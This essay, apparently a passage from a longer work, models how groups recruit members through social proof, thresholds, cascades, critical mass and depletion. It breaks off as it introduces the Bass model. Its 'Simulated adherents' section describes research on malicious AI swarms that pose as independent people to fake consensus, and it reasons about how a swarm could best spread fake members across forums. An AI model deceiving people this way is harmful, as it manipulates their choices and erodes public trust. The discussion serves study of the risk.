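In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a single vote. They randomly gave about 100,000 comments on a social news website a positive vote, a negative vote or no vote. The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to vote for it if it had received the positive vote, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Negative votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

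In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned early success on four websites. Healy (2014) describes the experiments in *success breeds success up to a point*. On the fundraising site Kickstarter, the researchers donated to 100 of 200 projects that had no backers yet. Of these, 70% then attracted money from someone else, compared with 39% of the others. Giving product reviews "very helpful" ratings and productive Wikipedia editors awards also led other users to give them more.

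The researchers then varied the size of the boost. Among Kickstarter projects with no initial donor, 32% attracted backers. One initial donor raised the share attracting further backers to 74%. Four raised it to 87%, but the difference between one and four was not statistically significant. Yong (2014), in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, reports a similar result for product reviews, where four favourable ratings had little more effect than one.

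The weakest result came from petitions on Change.org. The researchers added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions. Those 100 then gained an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the other 100. The difference could have been due to chance, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues ran a larger test (*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, 2016). They wrote 400 petitions on economic inequality and had 5, 23, 41 or 59 volunteers sign each one immediately. These signatures were too few to get a petition onto the site's list of popular petitions, so they could affect later visitors only through the visible count.

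Much of the response came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one who signed 321. From people who signed only one, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 signatures, and those that started with 23, 41 and 59 gained 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81. The effect was statistically significant but tiny. It took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more, so in chain-recruitment terms the visible count added about 0.006 to R.

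The volunteers were strangers to the people who saw their names. The researchers expect friends' signatures to have a stronger effect, and popularity to matter more where it also brings a petition to more people's attention.

### Growth when the chance of joining rises with size

Suppose a recruiter makes a steady number of contacts, and each contacted person's chance of joining is proportional to N^a. N is the number of members and the exponent a measures how strongly the chance responds to it. Then

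dN/dt = k·N^a

where k is proportional to the number of contacts. This is the equation behind the four shapes of growth, with a in place of r. If a is below one and the group starts with N₀ members, the solution is

N(t) = [N₀^(1−a) + (1 − a)·k·t]^(1/(1−a))

Once the group is much larger than it was at the start, N grows roughly as t^(1/(1−a)). With a = 0.5, N again grows with the square of time, while a = 0.25 gives t^(4/3), which is only slightly faster than linear. As before, growth is exponential when a is one and hyperbolic when a is higher.

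With social proof, doubling the contacts has the same effect as doubling the time, because k and t appear in the solution only as a product. If the exponent is 0.5, doubling the contacts eventually makes the group four times as large, whereas doubling the direct recruits in a chain only doubles the total.

In practice, the chance of joining will level off long before it reaches 100%. From then on, growth is linear again, though faster than at the start. The table gives results for a group that starts with 100 members, when 1% of contacted people join.

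| How the chance depends on group size | Members after a year at 10,000 contacts a month | Chance of joining by then | Members after a year at 20,000 contacts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (a = 0) | 1,300 | 1% | 2,500 |
| a = 0.25 | 2,150 | 2.2% | 5,070 |
| a = 0.5 | 4,900 | 7% | 16,900 |
| a = 1, levelling off at 3% | 3,570 | 3% | 7,170 |

In the last row, growth at the lower number of contacts is exponential for about five weeks, then settles at 300 people a month, three times the original pace. Without the 3% limit, everyone contacted would be joining by the fifth month.

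### Which exponent fits the experiments?

Comparing the responses to a small and a large number of visible adherents gives a rough estimate of a:

a = ln(ratio of responses) / ln(ratio of visible adherents)

| Response | Visible adherents | Result | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by who looked up | 1 and 15 | 42% and 86% | 0.26 |
| Passers-by who stopped | 1 and 15 | 4% and 40% | 0.85 |
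| Kickstarter projects that attracted another donor | 1 and 4 | 74% and 87% | 0.12 |
| Signatures per petition from people who signed only one | 5 and 59 | 0.47 and 0.81 | 0.22 |

All four estimates are below one. The Kickstarter figure is probably too low, because a share that starts at 74% has little room to rise. If potential donors decide independently, the percentages imply that four initial donors brought in about 1.5 times as many further donations as one did, which makes *a* about 0.3.

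The high estimate for people who stopped matters because stopping takes more commitment than looking up, and joining a group takes more still. Part of the gap between the two estimates has the same cause as the low Kickstarter figure, since a chance that starts at 42% can only slightly more than double before it reaches 100%. Where few people join at first, the chance could rise almost in proportion to group size for a while. The petitions are evidence against this, because few people signed them and the exponent was still low. The average number of signatures does rise by more at each step, which is the opposite of diminishing returns, but with 100 petitions at each level, the increases total only 4, 11 and 19 signatures. Even the steepest step implies an exponent of about 0.7.

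The experiments therefore suggest that the chance of joining rises quickly with the first few visible adherents and then levels off. A campaign that contacts people at a steady rate would grow somewhat faster than linearly at first, then linearly at a higher rate than it started with. None of the experiments used more than 59 visible adherents, so they can't rule out that the chance rises again when a movement has thousands of members and begins to look like a majority. Yong quotes Duncan Watts's warning that these websites are simple and special compared with the systems we really care about.

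Data on whole petition campaigns also show little sign of self-sustaining growth. *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2017) measured how far British and American petitions reached new signers over time. This outreach fell to 0.1% of its starting level after 10 hours in Britain and 30 hours in the United States. Fewer than 1% of the British petitions reached the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response. Fading novelty seems to have outweighed the attraction of a rising signature count, which would have made successful petitions speed up as they grew if it had been strong enough.

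In *A Field-Experimental Study of Emergent Mobilization in Online Collective Action*, Gonzalez Vaillant, Tyagi and colleagues (2015) found very large differences in the final support for similar petitions on Change.org. Growth was erratic, and unpopular petitions sometimes revived unexpectedly. The researchers attribute this to the accidental recruitment of people who then mobilised others (chain recruitment).

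Even weak social proof could matter a great deal when recruits also recruit others. The two effects multiply, so the exponent in the growth equation becomes 1 + a. With a at 0.25, growth would be slightly faster than exponential for as long as the success rate kept rising. Social proof could also lift R above one when a group reaches a certain size, which is one way a tipping point can arise.

### When visible numbers put people off

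Showing how many people have joined can deter others when the number is low. Only 32% of the Kickstarter projects without an initial donor attracted any backers, against 74% of those with one, and an empty list of donors may have discouraged people. People who try a group while it is nearly empty may also decide never to return, even though they might have liked it later. Iyer and Adamic, in *When Can Overambitious Seeding Cost You?*, build this possibility into models of products that people use with their friends. In their simulations, offering the product to everyone at once often leads to less use in the long run than introducing it gradually.

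Growth can also put people off. Iyer and Adamic review models with "hipsters", who avoid or abandon products that become too popular. In one of these models, a product that starts with no users can end up with the majority. They also describe the "Groupon effect", in which exposure to a larger audience can have unwanted consequences such as worse reviews. A new audience may include more people whom the product doesn't suit.

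Visible support for a fundraising campaign may make people think that no more donors are needed. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* reports this effect in data from a donation website and two laboratory experiments. Someone who sees that a campaign has nearly reached its target may reasonably conclude that their money would do more good elsewhere. A movement that claims to be winning could lose volunteers in the same way, although a religion or a party rarely has a target at which it would stop recruiting.

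Visible opponents also influence people. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) tested supportive and opposing comments under Facebook advertisements and in a survey experiment. Opposing comments reduced donations by 7.2% in the survey experiment, but on Facebook, advertisements with opposing comments got more clicks than those with supportive ones. A recruiter who judged the campaign by clicks could have wrongly concluded that opposing comments helped.

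If each extra member makes the next person less willing to join, a is negative. At a = −1, the chance of joining halves whenever the group doubles, and the group grows with the square root of time, so reaching twice the size takes four times as long. A negative a could arise when the public dislikes a group's members, since growth makes them more conspicuous. The sign of a may also differ between audiences. For example, a march might encourage sympathisers but alarm everybody else.

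### Simulated adherents

A recruiter who has no followers can easily invent some with software. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that do this together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were often detectable because they posted the same text at the same time. Agents in a swarm could instead pose as independent members of many communities and make an opinion look widely held in all of them.

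Schroeder and colleagues treat AI-supported election interference as a fact, citing campaigns in four countries in 2024, but they describe the routes from swarms to political harm as conditional. They don't measure how many people a fabricated consensus persuades. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), published over a year later, still describes the infiltration of online communities as a plausible scenario. The best-known operation before generative AI, by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its posts. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI would overcome the limits on cost and speed that held back such human-run campaigns, which would increase the number of contacts but wouldn't show that each contact is persuasive.

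A few experiments have tested whether groups of AI agents can produce social proof. Song and colleagues had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents that all took the same side. The arguments were the same in each case. Three agents shifted opinions more than one, and participants reported more pressure to agree. Five agents shifted opinions no more than three, and more people in the five-agent condition moved away from the agents' position. The pressure was mainly normative, which is odd because software cannot approve of anyone. Agreement among agents should be less persuasive as evidence, because several agents may run on the same model and add no independent knowledge. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites research in which users did not treat agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability, but also notes that people can rely more on robots when a task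 is very uncertain.

The proportion of AI agents in a group also matters. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and agents describe an abstract shape to randomly chosen partners over 40 rounds. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they adapted to the humans and agreement rose by 8%. When they made up a third, agreement fell by 23%. At three quarters, agreement was strong again, but the humans had moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape. People at first resisted expressions from partners they took to be AI, then gradually adopted them as they became the norm. But people have much more reason to resist joining a cause than to resist a new way of describing a shape.

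Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, found that no symbolic award made Reddit users more active, whether the account giving it looked human or announced that it was a bot. They compared 2,442 posts and comments across eight kinds of award and a control group. Users told that a bot had picked them in a lottery wrote less afterwards, but this could be chance, because the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. They caution that people may be less resistant to bots that hold humanlike conversations.

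Diminishing returns limit what a recruiter can gain from a large crowd of fake supporters. On Kickstarter, one early donor had most of the effect of four, and at the rate found for petitions, 15,000 fake signatures would bring in 100 real ones. Van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) concluded that manipulation may work mainly for those who could not otherwise achieve any early success. A swarm would therefore gain more recruits by placing three members in each of a thousand small forums than by placing 3,000 in one. But twice as many forums would need twice as many fake members, so the number of recruits would grow linearly with the size of the swarm.

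Fake members can make growth faster from the start but also keep it close to linear. A recruiter who displays 10,000 invented members from the first day immediately gets the success rate that goes with that number. Each real recruit then barely changes the visible total, so recruiting more people does little to raise the success rate until real members make up a substantial share of the count. Using many coordinated accounts also gives investigators more to find.

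### If people find out

Software can still influence people who know it is software, even though fake members should stop counting as evidence once they are exposed. In the experiment in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants recognised a bot in their network but still moved towards its beliefs, followed it and sought out people who agreed with it. The bot was giving accurate information, so they had a reason to listen. A recruit who discovers that most of the group's members were fake has been deceived, and might react very differently.

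Schroeder and colleagues warn that if people learn that much of what they read online comes from software, they may trust platforms and each other less. Some manipulators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion. Genuine users could also be accused of being bots. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) notes that such accusations have become more common, but that there is little evidence about what makes people suspicious. General distrust would also weaken social proof for honest groups, because people would doubt that their supporters were real.

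The experiments with AI agents don't measure how many people still join after a group's fake members are exposed. If people just subtracted the fakes, then with an exponent of 0.25, learning that half the members are invented would lower the chance of joining by only 16%. A much larger fall would mean that people had also stopped believing that the other half were real.

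## Thresholds, critical mass and network effects

The experiments on social proof measure averages, such as the share of passers-by who stop when 15 others are looking up. But people differ in their thresholds, the number or share of others who must have joined before they will. Some will join a group that nobody else has joined, while others wait until most of their friends belong. When growth depends on thresholds, a group can stay tiny for years despite constant recruiting effort and then take in almost everyone within weeks.

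### A crowd of 100 people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Those two are enough to bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

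If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, and he warns against inferring what people want from what a crowd does.

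The general rule is simple. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Growth stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

Granovetter also found a sudden jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, rather than being evenly spaced. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six of the 100 people riot, but just above that value nearly all of them do. The slightly wider spread adds just enough people with low thresholds to set off the rest, even though the average threshold stays the same.

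The outcome also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 form at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody is willing to start. In another 14%, one person starts but nobody joins, because nobody has a threshold of 1. Just over half of the crowds thus produce one rioter or none, while a crowd that matched the city exactly would produce 100.

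A forecast for a single group can thus fail even if it is based on an excellent survey, while a forecast for many groups can be fairly good. If each crowd has a 10% chance of a large riot, a town with one crowd will probably stay calm, and a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one large riot. Growth within each crowd is far from linear, but the expected number of large riots rises in proportion to the number of crowds.

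### Do small random acts make crowds more predictable?

In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them make occasional errors, at an average rate of 3%, so that they sometimes join too early, hold back too long or drop out again. With thresholds at the critical spread of 12.2, groups of 100 without errors reached almost full participation in a quarter of cases and failed in the rest. With errors, almost every group of 100 reached full participation within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined early and filled the gap in thresholds. Groups of 1,000 took ten rounds, while the outcome for groups of ten remained unpredictable.

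Large populations may therefore be easier to forecast than the example of the square suggests. Random acts can also start a movement that has too few natural instigators, and Macy and Evtushenko suggest this may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Their result depends on people making mistakes independently and being free to repeat them. But someone who joins a banned protest too early may be in prison by the next one, and a rumour of violence can keep everybody at home at once.

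### Cascades among people who see only their own contacts

Everyone in the square can see everyone else, but in most recruitment, people know mainly what their own friends are doing, and friends may count for more than strangers. In Granovetter's example, a man will riot once half the crowd does, and 48 of 100 people are rioting, including 15 of his 20 friends there. If he gives friends double weight, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. But friendships can also stop a riot, because the person with the next-lowest threshold may be watching friends who have held back. Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, and in most of the settings they tried, the most common result was a single rioter.

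*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) works out when one person can set off a cascade across a whole network. In the model, people join once the share of their contacts who have joined reaches a threshold φ. A single adherent is therefore enough to recruit anyone they know who has no more than 1/φ contacts. Watts calls these people vulnerable. If φ is 0.18 for everybody, they are the people with five contacts or fewer.

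A cascade that starts with one person has to spread through vulnerable people at first, since nobody else will respond to a single adherent. It can become very large only if

Σ k(k − 1)·ρ_k·p_k > z

Here p_k is the share of people who have k contacts, ρ_k is the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. Dividing both sides by z turns the left side into R, the average number of vulnerable people whom each vulnerable recruit brings in, and gives the familiar condition that R must be greater than one.

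In an ordinary chain, recruits with more acquaintances bring in more people. In Watts's model, extra contacts help only up to a point, because someone with many contacts is influenced less by each one. If people form ties at random and φ is 0.18, R is about 1.9 with an average of three contacts per person, 1.3 with five and 0.6 with seven.

Near the upper limit for contacts, large cascades become very rare and very large. Once the vulnerable people have joined, the others see several adherents among their contacts and join too. In one set of 1,000 simulated attempts, one cascade took over the entire network and the rest died out early. Watts found nothing that would have distinguished the successful starting point from the failures in advance. Hundreds of failed recruitment attempts are therefore weak evidence that a community is safe.

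In *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, Whitney studied how these rare cascades spread beyond the small cluster where they begin. Typically, two people who have joined share a friend who will join only after two contacts have, and that friend then spreads the cascade to another cluster. Networks of the same size and average number of contacts differed greatly in how many such arrangements they contained. Whitney concludes that averages are unlikely to identify which networks are susceptible to cascades.

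Watts considers random networks only a first approximation to real ones. In real social circles, a person's friends often know each other, which matters a great deal when it takes more than one adherent to persuade someone.

### When one contact is not enough

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish simple contagions, which a person can catch from one source, from complex contagions, which require at least two. Colds and football scores spread as simple contagions, while joining a strike may be a complex one.

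Several conversations with the same friend count as only one source. If each conversation has a 10% chance of success, five give a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). But if a person will join only when two different friends belong, five conversations with one member won't recruit them. Centola and Macy suggest four reasons people might wait for a second source. Taking part may be less of a burden or achieve more when others do it too, a claim is more credible from several people, friends' participation makes an act seem legitimate, and excitement builds in gatherings.

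This changes which friendships matter for recruitment. News of a banned trade union can travel between two towns through two cousins who phone each other, but the cousin in the second town then has only one friend in the union. For membership to spread too, several people in one town must know several in the other, which Centola and Macy call a wide bridge. In their simulations, replacing local ties with random distant ones was more likely to stop a contagion altogether when people had higher thresholds.

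*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the idea on 1,528 people who joined an online health community. The experiment assigned each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and emailed that person whenever a buddy registered for a health forum. Each of the six trials used a pair of networks of 98, 128 or 144 people. In one network, a person's buddies tended to share buddies with each other, while in the other, the ties were random. Everyone in a pair had the same number of buddies, so only the pattern of ties differed.

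After three weeks, the forum had reached 54% of people in the clustered networks on average and 38% in the random ones. It also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second buddy's registration made people significantly more likely to register, and a third had a smaller effect. Further registrations had no significant effect, though few people had that many buddies register.

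The experiment supports reinforcement more than strict thresholds, because the forum reached more than a third of the people in the random networks, where the earliest recruits could have had only one registered buddy. The buddies were also strangers, and registering for a free website is much less of a commitment than joining a strike. People might need fewer signals if they come from close friends, and more before making a risky commitment.

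Later theoretical work disputes the claim about distant ties. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that they speed up spread if people sometimes join before reaching their threshold. *Complex contagions* (2022) describes wide bridges forming between distant groups on sites such as Facebook, so these bridges no longer depend on geography. But a movement that depends on reinforcement still needs converts whose friends outside the movement also know other members.

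### Committed minorities and the 25% result

Thresholds also matter when a group wants to replace an established habit. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

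In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the other players adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, which in a group of 24 means five people and six. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the larger minority succeeded and the smaller one failed.

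The researchers had predicted a tipping point from a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most in their recent encounters. With the memory lengths that players seemed to use, the predicted tipping point approaches 24.3% in large populations. It would be higher if people had longer memories. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value, and earlier theories had proposed anything from 10% to 40%.

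The experiment is good evidence that a minority can tip a group, but the 25% figure is hard to apply to recruitment. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another and earned money by agreeing with whoever they met, but a person who joins a sect may lose friends and money. Players also met the minority about as often as chance would predict, whereas members of a real movement spend much of their time with one another. Finally, the researchers supplied the first 25%, who never changed their minds. A recruiter would have to win over that share of the group before the tipping point could help.

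The minority also can't tell how close it is to the threshold. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* quotes Centola as saying that a group at 24% sees very little effect, which can be disheartening, and that people tend to give up when their effort falters. Anyone assessing a movement's potential has the same problem, since a trial with 15% support could show no spread at all and still not reliably predict what would happen at 30%.

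### Network effects and critical mass

The players in the naming game gained more from a name when more people used it, which is a network effect. The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs analysed such effects in communications services in 1974. A simple example in the style of his analysis shows how critical mass arises.

Suppose a messaging service costs $16 a month, and its value to each person is proportional to the share of the population who use it. If everyone used it, the keenest person would value it at $100 a month, the least keen at nothing, and the rest would be evenly spread between them. When a share x of people use the service, it is worth $16 or more only to those who would value it at $16/x or more if everyone used it. The share who want it is therefore

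F(x) = 1 − 0.16/x

for any x above 0.16, and zero below that.

| Share who use the service now | Share who want it at that size |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 22% | 27% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% |

Setting F(x) equal to x gives x² − x + 0.16 = 0, which has the solutions 0.2 and 0.8. Membership can also stay at zero, because nobody wants a messaging service without users. Zero and 80% are stable, since membership returns to them after a small disturbance. The balance at 20% is unstable and is the critical mass. If membership starts at 18%, users leave until none remain, but if it starts at 22%, it rises to 27%, then 41%, 61%, 74% and 78%.

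This is Granovetter's equation with a different set of thresholds. Even the keenest person waits until 16% have joined, so the service has no natural instigators. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling applied similar reasoning to seminar attendance, bank runs and revolutions, and his main finding was that the same preferences can lead to several different stable outcomes.

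Near critical mass, small differences in effort have large effects. In a population of 1,000, a recruiter who signs up 190 people eventually has no members, while one who signs up 210, about a tenth more, ends up with 800. But a recruiter who signs up 400 also ends up with 800, so membership grows faster than linearly with effort only when the extra effort takes it past critical mass. Membership also grows faster than linearly over time only for a while, because the gains in the example start to shrink after membership passes 61%.

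Critical mass also means that a sponsor might not have to pay for every new generation of recruits. The sponsor could pay people to join until membership passed 20% and then stop, provided that a group of that size was worth joining without payment.

### Does value grow as the square of membership?

In this example, doubling the membership doubles the value to each member, so the total value quadruples. This is an instance of Metcalfe's law, named after Ethernet co-inventor Robert Metcalfe, under which a network's value grows as the square of its membership. The number of possible pairs of members grows at roughly the same rate.

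Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly criticized Metcalfe's law in a 2006 article. Their main objection was that most possible connections have little or no value, because people want to talk to only a small fraction of the other members. They also pointed out that, under the law, two networks of n and m members would each gain value proportional to n·m by connecting. The operator of a large network should then be willing to connect to a small one for free, yet such operators often refuse or demand payment. They proposed that a network's value grows as n·log(n) instead.

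When membership rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the value to each member rises a thousandfold under Metcalfe's law but only doubles under the critics' rule. If a recruiter contacts people at a steady rate, and each person's chance of joining is proportional to that value, Metcalfe's law gives exponential growth until the chance levels off, while the critics' rule gives growth only slightly faster than linear.

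In 2015, Xing-Zhou Zhang, Jing-Jie Liu and Zhi-Wei Xu found that a model in which value grows with the square of the number of users fitted data from Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent better than the alternatives. But they measured value by revenue, and both companies were also adding services and learning to sell more advertising as they grew. Revenue per user could therefore rise even if users gained nothing from additional members.

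For recruitment, the critics' objection seems stronger. People decide whether to join based on what they would gain, and few benefit equally from every other member. If someone cares about 20 friends, she gets most of a group's value when those friends join, and another million members may add little. The critical mass she needs before joining is also a share of those 20 friends. A service or movement can therefore pass critical mass in one school or congregation while remaining negligible nationally.

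### Hidden support and sudden revolutions

People can see how many others have joined but not how many would like to. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people under a repressive government hide what they think, which he called preference falsification. Each person sees apparently loyal neighbours and stays quiet too. A small event can then prompt a few people to express their opposition openly, and their example shows others that opposition is safer and more common than it looked. Macy and Evtushenko note that this is one explanation for why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as a surprise.

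Hidden preferences make forecasting harder than in Granovetter's square, because people won't answer surveys about their thresholds honestly. Kuran thought such revolutions would keep surprising people for this reason. After a revolution, people have a motive to exaggerate how long they had opposed the old government, so later interviews can't reliably establish what their thresholds were. The theory is plausible but hard to test, because almost any sudden revolution fits some set of hidden thresholds.

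A change that affects everyone at once can also look like a threshold cascade. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig drew about 70,000 people on 9 October 1989 and about 120,000 a week later. The size of the first crowd probably encouraged others to join. But the security forces had also not fired on it, which made protesting seem less risky for everyone, including people whose decision didn't depend on what their neighbours did.

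The best-known estimate of how many people a revolution needs comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Using data collected with Maria Stephan on campaigns to remove governments or win territorial independence, Chenoweth reported that none had failed if at least 3.5% of the population was actively taking part when participation peaked. That would be about 12 million people in the United States. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and described the figure as a rule of thumb about past campaigns, not a law.

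The 3.5% figure describes when campaigns won, but it is often mistaken for a critical mass, which is the size at which growth sustains itself. Few campaigns have been that large, and most successful campaigns were smaller. Large crowds are also a sign that a government is already unpopular, so when 3.5% of the population protests, a majority may support them. A sect that recruited 3.5% of a hostile population would have no such support. This difference in existing support is also why the figure doesn't conflict with the 25% of the naming game, where nobody already preferred the new name before the confederates arrived.

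### Starting a costly commitment and keeping it going

The messaging example also shows what happens as membership becomes more burdensome. The burden could be money, time or the risk of arrest, as long as people weigh it against what they get from the group.

| Monthly cost | Critical mass | Stable size above it |
|---|---|---|
| $9 | 10% | 90% |
| $16 | 20% | 80% |
| $24 | 40% | 60% |
| $26 | none | none |

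The higher the cost to members, the larger a new group must be before it can grow unaided, and the smaller the size it can eventually sustain. When that cost is $24, a new group with 30% of the population shrinks to nothing, while an established group with 60% survives because it already has enough members.

Thresholds therefore speed up recruitment above critical mass and block it below. A petition that takes a minute to sign can spread from one person, because many people will sign without waiting for others. Fewer people will go first in a strike or an illegal movement, so the early members must be recruited directly or join out of existing loyalty or a shared grievance. However, how much the effort or risk of joining matters depends on the setting. When Centola and colleagues added a bias towards the old convention to their model, the committed minority needed to overturn it was only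 marginally larger.

An established group can also collapse. If the cost in the example rises slowly from $16 to $25, membership falls from 80% to 50%. At $26 no size above zero is stable, and each departure makes the group less valuable to those who remain, until everyone has left. Kuran's reasoning also applies here, because members who privately want to leave may stay only while they think nobody else wants to.

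## Running out of people: depletion, dropout and warnings

A group that has passed its critical mass can still run out of people to recruit. As people join, refuse or are warned, fewer potential recruits remain, so more of the group's approaches fail. If a share s of the original pool is still open to joining and recruits approach people at random, each recruit brings in R·s others on average. With an R of 1.5, that is 1.5 people at the start, 1.2 when a fifth of the pool has joined, and one when a third has joined. Growth peaks when s falls to 1/R, as in the model of radicalization.

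Recruitment continues beyond the peak, because the recruits who are active by then still bring in some people, though too few to replace themselves. Epidemiologists work out where such a process ends with the final-size equation

z = 1 − e^(−R·z)

where z is the share of the pool that has joined by the time the last chain dies out. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) explains the equation by asking how anyone escapes. By the end, the average person in the pool has faced R·z approaches that would have succeeded. If these fall at random, the chance of facing none is e^(−R·z), which must equal the share left over, 1 − z.

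| R | Share of the pool that has joined when growth peaks | Share that has joined at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

The final share of the pool recruited rises sharply as R passes one, according to *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025). Raising R from 1 to 1.1 adds 18 percentage points, more than raising it from 2 to 3. The final share doesn't depend on how evenly recruiting is spread among recruits, according to *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018). If one recruit in ten does all the recruiting, chains die out early far more often, but with an R of 1.5 a chain that survives still reaches 58% of the pool.

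Depletion also weakens chains that would die out anyway. Suppose a recruiter directly recruits a tenth of the pool and R is 0.9. The formula N/(1 − R) would multiply that tenth by ten and predict that everybody joins. With depletion included, only 33% of the pool joins.

### When people have already said no

The final-size equation was designed for infections, where someone who escapes one exposure is just as easy to infect at the next. People who have refused to join a group may be much harder to recruit on a second attempt. If a refusal is final, recruits can succeed only with people nobody has approached yet, and the equation gives the share of the pool approached, not the share recruited. With an R of 1.5 and a success rate of 4%, members would approach 58% of the pool and recruit 2.3% of it. In a pool of 500,000, that is about 11,700 recruits, compared with 291,000 if people who refused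 remained as easy to recruit as before.

Real groups fall between these figures, because someone who was too busy last year may join this year, but someone who dislikes the group's beliefs probably won't. The figures are so far apart that we can't predict from R alone how large a group will become.

Refusals matter even more when friends share friends. Suppose everyone has ten friends and asks each of them once, with a success rate of 20%. Anna has asked all of hers, and Ben joined. He has nine other friends. If Anna knows none of them, he will bring in 1.8 people on average. If she knows five of them, on average one has already joined and four have refused. Ben can expect 0.8 recruits from the four friends Anna doesn't know. The four who refused her will add 0.8 if they are as open as before, 0.4 if they are half as likely to say yes, and none if their refusal was final. His total is therefore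 1.6, 1.2 or 0.8. The overlap alone only lowers it from 1.8 to 1.6, but final refusals would push R below one.

This may explain why models of disease give different results for clustering, the tendency of a person's contacts to know each other. *Dynamics of infectious disease in clustered networks with arbitrary degree distributions* (2010) finds that clustering slows an epidemic and reduces the number of people infected. In *Properties of highly clustered networks*, clustering makes it easier for an epidemic to start but still lowers the total number infected. Yet *Spread of infectious diseases through clustered populations* (2008) reports almost no effect in a highly clustered simulated population. An epidemic there needed only about a 5% chance of transmission per contact, so few shared contacts would already have caught the disease. The models have no equivalent of a refusal, so they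 probably understate how much clustering hinders recruitment.

On the other hand, hearing from several members can make people more likely to join, as in Centola's experiment with health forums. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) describes a study of invitations to join Facebook, in which people's decisions depended more on how many separate social circles their contacts on the site came from than on how many contacts they had there. Someone already invited by a colleague may therefore be influenced more by an invitation from a cousin than by one from a second colleague.

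R falls faster still if the most receptive people join first. Suppose a fifth of the pool accepts 15% of approaches and the rest accept 2.5%, for an average of 5%, and R starts at 1.5. When half of the receptive people have joined, about a tenth of the others have too. R is then just below one, although only 19% of the pool has joined. If everyone were equally receptive, R would fall to one when 33% had joined.

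### People who leave

The effect of dropout depends on whether members who leave later rejoin. *Understanding Social Contagion in Adoption Processes Using Dynamic Social Networks* models people who take up a product, abandon it and may take it up again. In the simplest model of this type, the group never runs out of people and settles at a fraction 1 − 1/R of the pool, which is a third if R is 1.5. If nobody who leaves returns, the group uses up its pool and eventually disappears, unless new people keep entering the pool.

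Former members can also warn others. Suppose a group has 1,000 members who stay two years on average, and it recruits from a pool of 100,000 people. If it replaces everyone who leaves, it will have 5,000 former members after ten years. If each of them persuades ten different people in the pool never to join, the group loses half its pool and R is half what it would have been. Former members are well placed to do this because the people they know are often the people current members hope to recruit.

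Rapid growth delays this friction. If members stay for two years on average, a group that doubles every year has about 72 former members for every 100 current ones, while a group that doubles every month has only six. But former members accumulate once growth slows, just as potential recruits are becoming scarce.

### Telling advertising from imitation

In 1969 Frank Bass published a model of how new products spread that separates outside influence from the influence of people who have already bought the product. Applied to recruitment, it is

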